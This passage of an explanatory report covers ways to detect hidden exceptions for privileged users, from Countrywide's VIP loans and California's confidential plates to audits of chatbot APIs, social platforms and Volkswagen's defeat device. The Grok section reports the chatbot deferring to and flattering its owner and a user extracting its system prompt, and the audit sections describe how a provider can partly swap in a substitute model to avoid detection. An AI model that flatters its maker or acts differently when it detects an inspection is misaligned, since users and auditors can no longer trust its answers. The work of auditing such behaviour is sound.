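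The program became public when news organisations reported that several lawmakers and officials had VIP loans (Inman, 2012). The House Oversight Committee's investigation came afterwards, led by Darrell Issa, a Republican who subpoenaed the mortgage files of members of Congress after he became the committee's chairman in 2011. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, questioned how Issa was conducting the inquiry (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Questions Raised About Chairman Issa’s Three-Year Campaign to Investigate Members of Congress*, 2012).

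The House Oversight Committee's *How Countrywide Used Its VIP Loan Program to Influence Washington Policymakers* (July 2012) concluded that Countrywide had used VIP loans to help its lobbying and strengthen its relationship with Fannie Mae. The committee could establish the pattern because it had the company's log, internal emails and loan files, none of which a borrower could have obtained by applying for a mortgage.

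### California's confidential number plates

In 1978 California began hiding police officers' addresses in Department of Motor Vehicles records so that criminals could not use the records to find the officers' homes. The state later extended the program to many other public employees, including museum guards, and to their families. By 2008 it covered 996,716 vehicles registered to people connected with 1,800 agencies, according to the Orange County Register text that Agent009 reposted in *Special License Plates Shield California Officials From Tickets*. Later reports put the number at 1.5 million.

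Hiding the addresses also disrupted automated fines. When a camera at a toll road or red light photographs a number plate, the agency that operates it asks the DMV where to send the bill. NBC San Diego's *Red Light Loophole for Traffic Scofflaws* reported that state law barred the DMV from giving protected home addresses to the agencies that collected tolls, parking fines and camera fines. The cameras still recorded these drivers' violations, but the agencies had nowhere to send the notices.

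*Special license plates shield officials from traffic tickets* (Muir, 2008) opens the Register's investigation with a Toyota using a toll road for free for the 470th time. The New American reports that the newspaper found 14,535 unpaid trips by 3,722 vehicles with confidential plates in five years of the toll road's logs. That is about four trips per vehicle, so the Toyota was an extreme case. The 3,722 vehicles were fewer than 1 in 250 of those with protected plates, though many of the others may never have used that road. Reason's *Above the Law* (2010) reports that drivers with such plates cost the authorities $10,000 a month on the San Francisco Bay Area's toll bridges.

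This exemption was fully automated, but nobody had to program it as an exemption. The agency's system needed both a violation and an address to issue a fine, and it had no address for these drivers. A search for a list of people exempt from tolls would have found nothing, because the list was in another agency's database and served a different purpose.

Techdirt's *Special License Plates Let Certain California State Employees Avoid Tolls* (2008) calls the loophole an unintended consequence, which fairly describes how it began, but the state had chances to close it. The Register, quoted in Reason's *Petty Tyranny in California*, found that officials had warned that the program was no longer necessary because newer laws made everyone's DMV records confidential. California expanded it anyway. Leaving a gap in the data open is a choice once people know that it exempts a particular group.

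Some police officers also made a more deliberate exception. When they stopped a car and looked up its plate, the software showed that the driver was protected, and they often let the driver go. Because the officers made this decision themselves, giving toll agencies the missing addresses would not have ended the practice.

California could have collected the tolls without revealing any driver's address to the toll agency. For example, the DMV could have mailed the notices itself.

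The Register found the exemption by looking at what happened after each violation. The toll road's computers had recorded the unpaid trips, but no bills followed. The same method can reveal other exceptions caused by missing data. An auditor can count how many recorded violations lead to a penalty for each group of users, then investigate any group for which the process repeatedly stops before a penalty. But this requires the operator's logs, because an outsider who sees a car pass through a toll gate cannot tell whether its owner will get a bill.

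## Chatbots: favoured people and unequal access

Three times in 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok caught it favouring Elon Musk. He benefited as a topic of discussion, not as a user, but an operator could use similar means to favour any user its software can identify.

### Grok and its owner

The system-prompt line against sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation became public over the weekend of 22–23 February 2025. Al-Sibai reports in *Get Grokked* that a user asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X and demanded to see its instructions, and the reply included the line. VentureBeat credits the screenshots to an X user called "Wyatt Walls". Igor Babuschkin, who blamed an employee acting alone, told users that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", Fortune reported. According to The Decoder (2025), he also called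 the change "obviously not in line with our values", and xAI reversed it after users complained.

If Babuschkin's account is right, Musk didn't order the change, and one employee could rewrite the instructions for every Grok user without approval. A company with controls that loose might also not notice a line that an employee added for a friend's account.

The July incident involved no such instruction. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. This surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Willison (2025) tested the behaviour with a newly bought subscription and described the result in *Grok*, a blog post of 11 July. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer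 in one word. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. The Decoder reported that other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and American immigration, and that xAI had not officially told Grok to follow Musk's views.

xAI explained the searches on 15 July in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt and published the new wording. The explanation fits what users saw, and it means that reading the old prompt would not have revealed the problem. Users found it because they could see what Grok was searching for.

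In November Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that Grok named Musk when a journalist, Jules Suzdaltsev, asked it for the greatest person in history. It also rated him fitter than LeBron James, a better fighter than Mike Tyson and smarter than Albert Einstein. Some of these posts later disappeared from X. Musk said that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to provoke silly answers. The Daily Beast objected that many of the prompts were open-ended.

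Users can push a chatbot into flattering almost anyone, but Suzdaltsev's question, as reported, doesn't mention Musk. Someone could have tested Musk's explanation by asking Grok the same questions hundreds of times with different names. If leading questions were the whole cause, Grok would have flattered other celebrities just as much. xAI's prompt, the posts Grok read on X and favouritism trained into the model could each have produced the same answers, and the published examples aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

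### How the same means could favour a user

The operator's software assembles the system prompt before each conversation. If the user has logged in, the software can look up the account and add a line such as "This customer is a partner, so answer in full." It could also send the account's requests to a better model, or raise the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, warn that companies may route accounts to different versions of a model without saying so, and that a chatbot may respond to signals such as a browser's fingerprint even after the user has switched off memory. They list these as possibilities that a careful test has to control for, not as observed practices.

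The July incident suggests that favouritism could arise less deliberately. Grok 4 connected information about its maker with the question it was asked. A chatbot that has a user's name from a profile or an earlier conversation could similarly connect it with what the training data says about that person, and become more deferential without being instructed to.

An exception for one user would be much harder to find than the February line. Every Grok user received that line in their prompt, so any of them could expose it. A line added for one account appears only in that account's prompt, and the favoured user has little reason to look for it. Publishing the standard prompt, as xAI does, doesn't reveal what the software adds for certain accounts.

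As of early December 2026, no one has publicly documented a hidden per-user exception in a major chatbot. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because very few people have tested for one and unequal service can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

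### Disclosed differences in access

AI companies also openly treat some customers differently. Paying subscribers get models and usage limits that free users don't, and some organisations get different rules.

In June 2024, Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy in a post called *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to them. The post listed factors Anthropic weighs, such as an agency's legal authority and how independent its oversight is, but didn't name the agencies. In June 2025 the company announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security customers who work in classified environments. Whereas the 2024 exceptions changed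 only what customers were allowed to do, these models also respond differently, refusing less often when a user gives them classified material.

OpenAI has loosened safeguards for users it has vetted. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a program through which approved life-science institutions could get a less restricted version of the model. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber so that safeguards would interrupt legitimate security work less often. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. The reasoning is that a defender and an attacker can ask the same question about a software flaw, and the text alone often doesn't show which of them is asking.

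Companies also withhold some models from the public, at least for a time. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, and that it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Until then, only people the company chooses can use the model.

Because these differences are part of the stated policy, a fair identity swap has to compare two users with the same disclosed status, such as two vetted security researchers. The terms change often, so a tester has to read those in force on the day of the test. A disclosed program can also hide a favour. If a company admitted an investor's friend to a vetted program without vetting them, the published rules would not change, and only the application records would show the difference.

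### Comparing the answers from two accounts

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so two customers who ask the same question will usually get different answers even if the company treats them identically. A customer who wants to check whether they are treated equally has to collect many answers from each account and compare the two distributions.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that most later work builds on or competes with. They wanted to know whether companies that rent out Meta's Llama models were serving the versions that Meta had published. Their method also works for two accounts, A and B:

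1. Send the same prompts many times from each account.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Average these counts for pairs within A, for pairs within B, and for pairs with one answer from each account.
4. Compute distance = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B).
5. Shuffle the account labels at random, compute the distance again, and repeat this about a thousand times.

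If answers from the same account match in 12 positions on average and answers from different accounts match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 6, the accounts probably receive answers from different distributions. The distance is an estimate of a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered themselves. Some had watermarks in their output, and others were quantised, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save memory. The researchers used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about 10 answers per prompt. The test's median power (the share of real differences it detects) was 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. In a harder version that compared characters rather than tokens, the test always detected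 a switch to an unrelated model, but detected a switch between two Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

Researchers tested 31 commercial Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 as different from Meta's version. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services differed from Meta's version more than another model would have. The test can't show why a service differs, since a software error and an undisclosed cost-saving measure would both produce a flag.

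Gao and colleagues needed Meta's published weights as a reference, but a customer can compare two accounts with each other instead. Customers can therefore use the method on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Hidden instructions and partial substitution

An operator could recognise an auditor who repeatedly sends the same 25 prompts. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending 100 ordinary user questions once each. They ask their own copy of the model each question 100 times, score all the answers by how predictable their wording is, and note where the provider's answer ranks. If the provider serves the same model, its answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

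The test's score is how often it flagged a change, averaged as the share of altered answers rose from none to all. It scored 0.86 to 0.90 on hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards, 0.39 to 0.64 on models quantised to 4 bits, and only 0.05 to 0.13 on models quantised to 8 bits. The first result is encouraging because a hidden prompt is the simplest way to favour an account. But the prompts tested gave the model personas such as "Evil-Bot", which change nearly every answer. A line asking for slightly fuller advice would be harder to detect. The test also requires a copy of the model, which customers of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

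A provider can make detection harder by altering only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, applied Gao and colleagues' test to a provider that took 20% of its answers from a quantised model. The test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate.

Two methods handle such mixtures better. *KBF* (2026) tests how well a model recalls facts at the edge of its knowledge. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it detects 95% of cases once the provider diverts 15–34% of requests to a cheap substitute, or 22–55% to one of similar quality. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits and strings instead, because supposedly random output has patterns that differ between models. For pairs of models that differ enough, their method detects 85% of cases in which a provider diverts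 30% of requests, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

It also estimates the share of diverted requests. Let α be the share of the real model's answers that look unusual, q the same share for the substitute, and f the share observed from the provider. Then

diverted share = (f − α)/(q − α).

If 5% of the real model's answers and 65% of the substitute's look unusual, and 23% of the answers the tester receives do, the provider is sending (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05), or 30%, of requests to the substitute.

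A company that favours an account may well do so for all its requests, in which case a test can mix prompts on different subjects. But an exception might apply only to certain subjects. If it only relaxes refusals about computer security, and 5 of 100 everyday prompts concern security, the other 95 will hide the effect. A customer who suspects such an exception should ask only borderline security questions and count the refusals. If one account gets 60 refusals out of 100 and the other gets 40, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is below 1 in 100. Both accounts have to send the same questions, because a long run of borderline ones may trigger penalties for the account that sends them.

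### Cheaper tests and what they found

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that can detect a small change in a model from very few answers. The prompt and reply can each be a single token (a word or part of one). The test uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, but only 23% of the services accessible to the study on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, return these probabilities.

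Chauvin and colleagues get nearly the same sensitivity from text alone. They set the randomness to its minimum and look for prompts on which two next words are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both words now produces only one. They first collect 50 answers per prompt as a reference, and each later check needs only three answers to each of five prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their test scored 0.9, while the next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from one Mistral model to a quite different one.

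They looked for changes over time, but a customer could also compare two accounts by sending both the same tied prompts on the same day. Suppose one account gets two words equally often and the other always gets the same one. The chance that ten answers from the first account are all the same word, whichever it is, and so hide the difference is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. The test requires control over randomness, which programming interfaces often offer but chat apps generally don't.

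Such sensitive tests also detect harmless differences. Zhang and colleagues compared companies offering the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level software. A sensitive test may also flag two accounts that a company serves from different data centres, even though nobody chose to favour either one.

The clearest evidence of unequal service concerns resellers, not the companies that make the models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to offer official models and found that researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. It examined three of the services closely and found that some of their endpoints behaved as if they were running a different model from the one advertised. *KBF* compared price tiers on seven reseller platforms that advertised the same two Claude models at a low and a higher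 price. About 16% of answers on the cheaper tiers didn't match the reference, against 5–8% on the more expensive ones. The mismatches don't prove substitution, but they suggest that customers on the cheaper tiers often got something other than the advertised model.

### Tests on real chatbot accounts

Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test of equal treatment in the major chatbots. As a check on a larger study, they asked each model 200 questions about social stereotypes, three times from each of three accounts with the same subscription. The table gives the share of correct answers and the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the accounts were treated alike.

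| Chatbot | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant | 93.9% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 0.98 |
| Gemini Fast | 91.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.96 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The ChatGPT result is the least clear, since one account scored about three points lower than the others. A gap of that size isn't surprising among four comparisons, though. With about 600 answers per account, the test would miss many real differences of two or three points. It measured only correct answers, so it couldn't detect an account that got longer answers or fewer refusals.

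In the larger study, the same questions got more accurate answers through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs) than through their chat apps, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests, but the gap barely changed. They couldn't confirm that both routes led to the same model. A customer comparing two accounts should therefore test both through the same product, and finding no difference through the API is only weak evidence that the accounts get equal treatment in the app.

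Their precautions are a good guide to the rest of the design. They used the same network and subscription for all accounts, switched off memory, opened a new chat for every question and sent matching requests seconds apart. Without these steps, the effects of a model update or an old conversation could look like favouritism.

All these accounts were new and anonymous, however, so nobody had a reason to favour them. If a company favoured one customer in a thousand, a random sample of three accounts would include a favoured one only 0.3% of the time, and a random sample of a thousand would still include none 37% of the time. A paired test of an ordinary account against one belonging to a minister, a major investor or a large client would be far more informative.

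## Testing from outside with matched accounts and posts

A paired test, in which a famous and an ordinary user publish the same post, is simple in principle, but platforms change their software, make random errors and react to things the tester didn't mean to vary. To find out whether a platform removes celebrities' posts less often than other people's, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Read the stated policy and choose a rule that makes no exception for celebrities.
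2. Try out suitable posts on ordinary accounts to learn how often the platform removes them.
3. Pair each celebrity with an ordinary user whose account has a similar age, language, country and record of violations.
4. Have both publish the same post at about the same time, and toss a coin to decide who goes first, in case the platform treats the second copy as spam.
5. Report both posts in the same way, or report neither.
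6. Check both posts at fixed intervals from a third account, and ask the account holders about strikes and warnings.
7. Repeat with other posts and other pairs, then count the pairs in which the two users fared differently.

Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, describe a formal counterpart to this test called a "counterfactual regulation", which they credit to earlier work. It requires a platform to show similar feeds to users who are identical except for one property. Their procedure for checking compliance relies on data from the platform, so an outsider can't use it without the platform's cooperation.

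Repeating tests matters because platforms treat even ordinary users inconsistently. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), journalists created 70 new accounts, two of which posted the comment "You're so stupid". Instagram suspended one account but only hid the other's comment. If the second account had belonged to a celebrity, a tester with only this pair would have mistaken the difference for favouritism.

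The Markup also needed its comparison accounts to avoid mistaking missing photos for a penalty. Two days after 20 accounts posted comments resembling spam or bullying, only 24 of their 37 ordinary photos were visible on a test hashtag. The share was similar for the other accounts, with 54 of 77 photos visible, and nearly all the missing photos later reappeared.

A test can detect a large effect with very few posts. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks. The experiment varied the type of report, not the user's status, but a test of status could use the same design.

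### The Twitch audit

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the software that filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They created channels that nobody else watched, so no outsider had to read the hateful messages. One bot sent the messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notices of what AutoMod had blocked. They sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, using more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets.

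AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages at its strictest setting. The researchers then replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 of the messages it had missed, and AutoMod blocked all of them. It also blocked 98.5% of harmless sentences that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. The filter evidently reacts much more to certain words than to meaning.

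The researchers never varied the sender's status, so none of this tests for privileged users. But the audit suggests that a status test on Twitch would take little effort. When Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful messages, AutoMod blocked 35, and it blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. Reordering the messages didn't change any decision either. With a filter this consistent, a few repetitions would show whether a famous streamer's messages got through when an ordinary user's identical ones did not. The streamer wouldn't have to send anything hateful, since AutoMod blocks nearly all of the harmless sentences too.

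Some messages, mostly ones containing slurs, appeared neither in the chat nor in AutoMod's notices, and the researchers suspect that an earlier, site-wide filter stopped them. Either filter could contain an exception, so a tester would still have to work out which one had acted. Twitch also kept banning the bots, which forced the team to open 30 developer accounts, and a platform may treat suspected test accounts differently from those of real users.

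### The TikTok audit

In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) investigated whether TikTok was limiting the reach of one side in political disputes. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and US immigration enforcement. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, which gave them 556,946 observations. They measured reach as views per thousand followers.

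When they treated every hourly observation as independent, the difference between the two sides on Israel and Palestine had a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) When they used one value per account, the p-value was 0.81. The result for Trump also disappeared, and the immigration topic had too few videos to support a conclusion.

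The first analysis went wrong because a video's view count at three o'clock is nearly the same as at two o'clock. The 173,050 observations of videos on the three topics carried about as much information as 960 independent videos, which came from only a few dozen accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay showed this by assigning accounts to sides at random, so that any difference had to be due to chance. The hourly analysis still found a significant difference 95% of the time, while the account-level analysis found one 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

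The sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one and posted mostly in Arabic. The researchers also collected pro-Israel videos later, at a median of 128 hours after posting, compared with less than an hour for pro-Palestinian ones.

With 31 accounts in the Trump comparison and 25 in the Israel and Palestine comparison, the study could rule out only fairly large differences in reach, so it doesn't prove that TikTok treated both sides equally. But the method was sensitive enough to detect that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more reactions per view.

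This audit compared accounts by political position, not fame, and its measure of reach, views per follower, would be misleading for comparing famous and ordinary users. Among the accounts covering Trump, views rose roughly with the number of followers to the power of 0.73. At that rate, a celebrity with 100 times as many followers as an ordinary user would get about 29 times the views, or 71% fewer per follower. Even if TikTok secretly doubled the celebrity's views, the celebrity would still appear disadvantaged.

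A comparison of group averages would also miss a boost for one person. To find one, a tester has to follow that person's figures over time alongside those of similar accounts, as Graham and Andrejevic did with Elon Musk.

### Famous and ordinary users on Twitter

Outsiders can detect some forms of unequal treatment without anyone's cooperation. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, studied whether Twitter was hiding users without telling them, which the company denied. In April 2020 they ran three checks on each of more than 2.5 million public profiles: whether Twitter suggested the account to people searching for it, whether it appeared in search results for its exact name, and whether its tweets were visible in conversations. They started with four groups of users and worked outwards to the people those users interacted with.

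| Starting group | Average share of accounts hidden in some way |
|---|---|
| Random users | 2.34% |
| Suspected bots | 1.97% |
| Celebrities | 0.74% |
| French members of parliament | 0.50% |

These figures are weak evidence of favouritism towards celebrities, because each celebrity's network contained about 750 accounts on average, so almost all the accounts in that row belonged to other people. The researchers also didn't compare what hidden and visible users had posted.

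Le Merrer and colleagues mainly tested Twitter's explanation that bugs had caused some of the restrictions. In one network of 703 accounts, 45% were hidden, which is practically impossible if every account has the same 2.34% chance of being hidden. They concluded that a bug was unlikely, but their result rules out only a bug that affects users at random. A faulty spam detector that mistook one community's habits for spam would also produce clusters of hidden accounts.

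Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, came closer to testing the effect of status. They repeatedly checked about 25,000 American accounts in 2020 and 2021, and found that Twitter was less likely to hide verified and older accounts. *LAMBRETTA*, a 2022 study of Twitter's warning labels, similarly reports that tweets from accounts with more followers were more likely to go without a label.

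However, prominent users may behave better. According to *Analyzing User Characteristics of Hate Speech Spreaders on Social Media* (2023), users with fewer followers tended to reshare more hate speech. Testers have to read the posts to tell whether accounts are treated differently because of their status or their conduct.

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, then checked five months later which ones had disappeared. In their sample of eight languages, tweets by verified authors were 2 percentage points less likely to disappear than other tweets, after adjusting for follower count, account age and other factors. When the researchers also adjusted for scams and adult content, using a smaller set of tweets, the gap shrank to 1 point and was no longer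 statistically significant. In a separate sample from four countries, the gap was 4 to 5 points and clearly significant.

Even the larger gap isn't good evidence of an exception for verified users. It was measured on all tweets, including those that broke no rule, and some authors may have deleted their own tweets. The more relevant comparison would use only hateful tweets, but the main language sample contained just 706. About 1.4% of authors were verified, so if verified users posted hate as often as everyone else, they would have written only about ten of those tweets.

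### How many accounts a random sample needs

If a share p of accounts is exempt, a random sample of n accounts includes at least one exempt account with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Meta's cross-check list had 799,000 American entries in 2025. If we assume there are 250 million American accounts, p is about 0.32%, and a tester needs about 935 accounts for a 95% chance of including a listed one. A well-funded study could recruit that many people. However, not all entries are people, and a listed account isn't necessarily fully exempt.

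Testers need far fewer accounts if they sample from a group likely to include exempt users, such as national politicians or large advertisers. If one in ten members of the group is exempt, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one person in the country is exempt, the tester has to suspect that person first, because a random sample with the same chance of including them would need 95% of all accounts, or 237.5 million.

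Even a sample that includes exempt accounts may not reveal the exemption. The sample of 935 would contain about three listed accounts, and the tester wouldn't know which they were. Their status makes no difference until the software flags one of their posts. If that happens to 2% of listed accounts during the study, the tester needs a sample of about 47,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

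The tester would then see only that a post had stayed up, as posts often do anyway. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of hateful tweets were still online after five months. Suppose a platform removes a share r of ordinary users' posts of a certain kind, and decides each case independently. The probability that k such posts by an ordinary user all survive is (1 − r)ᵏ. This falls below 5% after 14 posts if r is 20%, and after two if r is 90%. Testers should therefore use material that the platform nearly always removes, such as the images that Li and colleagues reported for copyright violations.

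### A matched comparison

Suppose a tester has collected 200 pairs of equivalent posts, each pairing a prominent user's post with an ordinary user's. In 162 pairs the platform treated both posts alike. In 30 pairs it removed only the ordinary user's post, and in 8 it removed only the prominent user's.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only the 38 pairs with different outcomes. If status made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so one would expect about 19 of each kind. The test statistic is

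(30 − 8)²/(30 + 8) = 484/38 ≈ 12.7.

A value this high would occur by chance about once in 2,800 such tests. The platform's removal rate was 11 percentage points higher for ordinary users' posts than for prominent users' posts, since (30 − 8)/200 = 0.11. Prominent users lost posts too, so they evidently weren't completely exempt.

The result doesn't reveal the cause. The platform might have a whitelist or a higher threshold for famous users, or its moderators might recognise a name and hesitate without any instruction to do so. More people might also have reported the ordinary users' posts, if the tester didn't control for that.

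Poor matching could produce the same number without any favouritism. Suppose reviewers who can't see the names reread the 38 pairs and decide that the removed post was clearly worse than its partner in 20 of the 30 pairs and in 2 of the 8. Excluding those pairs leaves 10 against 6, and the statistic falls to (10 − 6)²/16 = 1, which is consistent with chance.

*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) describes a case in which comparing raw removal rates was misleading. Moderators removed a larger share of posts and comments from throwaway accounts, created for temporary anonymous use, than from identified ones. But when a researcher read 48 removed and 48 surviving items from each type of account, all the removed items had broken a rule and none of the surviving ones had. The study found no sign that moderators held the two types of account to different standards, though the samples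 were small enough that an error rate of up to about 6% in any group could have gone unnoticed.

The 200 pairs also have to come from enough different people. If 20 of the 30 telling pairs involved the same singer, they would be good evidence about that singer but weak evidence about celebrities in general. This is the same problem as in the TikTok example, and the solution is to count people rather than pairs when the question is about a group.

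### Testing without a celebrity account

A tester can open a hundred new accounts in a few days, but can't create one with ten million real followers and a decade of history. New accounts don't represent even ordinary users well. Instagram suspended two of The Markup's accounts the day after their creation, although they had posted only harmless material. If a tester compared a celebrity's account with accounts like these, some of the apparent favouritism towards the celebrity would be due to the platform's stricter treatment of new accounts.

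One substitute is to copy a famous person's posts. In May 2020 a Twitter user opened @SuspendThePres, an account that repeated Donald Trump's tweets word for word. Twitter suspended it after 68 hours for glorifying violence, according to The Independent's *Twitter account that just copies Trump tweets suspended for glorifying violence*. The account's creator told Mozilla's *Misinfo Monday* that three more suspensions followed, while the president's own tweets got only warning labels. HuffPost reports that the labels on two of Trump's tweets said it might be in the public interest to keep the tweet accessible.

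This method is cheap and doesn't need the famous person's consent. The comparison was imperfect because the copycat account was new and, as The Mary Sue noted, its profile asked people to report its tweets. But Trump's tweets must have attracted plenty of reports too, so reporting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Twitter had also publicly announced an exception for officials, so the experiment demonstrated a disclosed exception rather than a hidden one. To look for a hidden exception, a tester could copy the posts of a film star or investor whose status the policy doesn't mention, but would have to wait for that person to break a rule.

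Time to removal can reveal an advantage that the final outcome doesn't, such as the delays under cross-check. A tester who checks only once, months later, can't distinguish a post removed within an hour from one that lasted a month. Checking hourly shows the difference, and reporting both posts at the same moment gives them a common starting time. The reports must be of the same type, since Li and colleagues found that report type alone could make the difference between one day and more than three weeks. Posts still up when the study ends should count as lasting at least that long, because leaving them out would hide the longest delays.

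Users can also donate data that only they can see, such as strikes, warnings and reach statistics. Accountable Tech's *Meta's Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach* drew on posts from five participating Instagram accounts. The Markup used donated screenshots to decide what to test. Several users said they couldn't appeal when Instagram deleted their comments as spam, and the journalists reproduced this with their own account. However, people usually volunteer because they think a platform is suppressing them, and favoured users have no such complaint. Donations therefore reveal hidden penalties better than hidden privileges, unless the law gives researchers access to the platform's own records.

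Volunteers with listed accounts, such as celebrities, would provide the best evidence. They and ordinary users could post the same permitted material that software often removes by mistake, such as photographs taken after a mastectomy. If the platform repeatedly removed the ordinary users' copies and left the celebrities' up, that would show that the celebrities had better protection against mistaken removals, but not that they could get away with real violations. Testing that would require them to publish harmful material to millions of people, which few would agree to and no research ethics board should approve.

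A celebrity could also run the test for a few months, ask Meta to keep them off its list, and then run it again. Ordinary volunteers would publish the same posts throughout, to show whether Meta's software had changed. If removals then rose for the celebrity but not for the volunteers, the list would be the most likely explanation. If nothing changed, the celebrity might never have been on the list, or Meta might not have acted on the request.

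## When the system recognises the inspector: Volkswagen and Uber

A paired test is informative only if the operator treats the testers like everyone else, which Volkswagen and Uber did not do. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an official emissions test, and Uber's app showed some government officials cars that didn't exist. In both cases, the officials saw something different from what ordinary customers got.

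### Volkswagen's two driving modes

Carmakers must certify that a model meets federal emissions limits before selling it in the United States. In the main laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They concluded that the engine couldn't meet a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and still attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the published schedules. During a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limit. On the road, it ran with much weaker emissions controls and produced up to 40 times as much NOx as the law allowed.

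According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software also used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. None of these identifies the driver. In the notation for privileged-user exceptions, the software responded to the context x, not the user u, so an EPA inspector driving the car on the road would have got the dirty mode too.

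Regulators knew that carmakers sometimes cheated in this way. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that the EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen of using them in 1973. But the agency tested only a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory and otherwise relied on manufacturers to test cars after production, and neither kind of test revealed the problem.

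### The road measurements

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen wanted to know whether diesel cars in the United States polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, as studies had found in Europe. They weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

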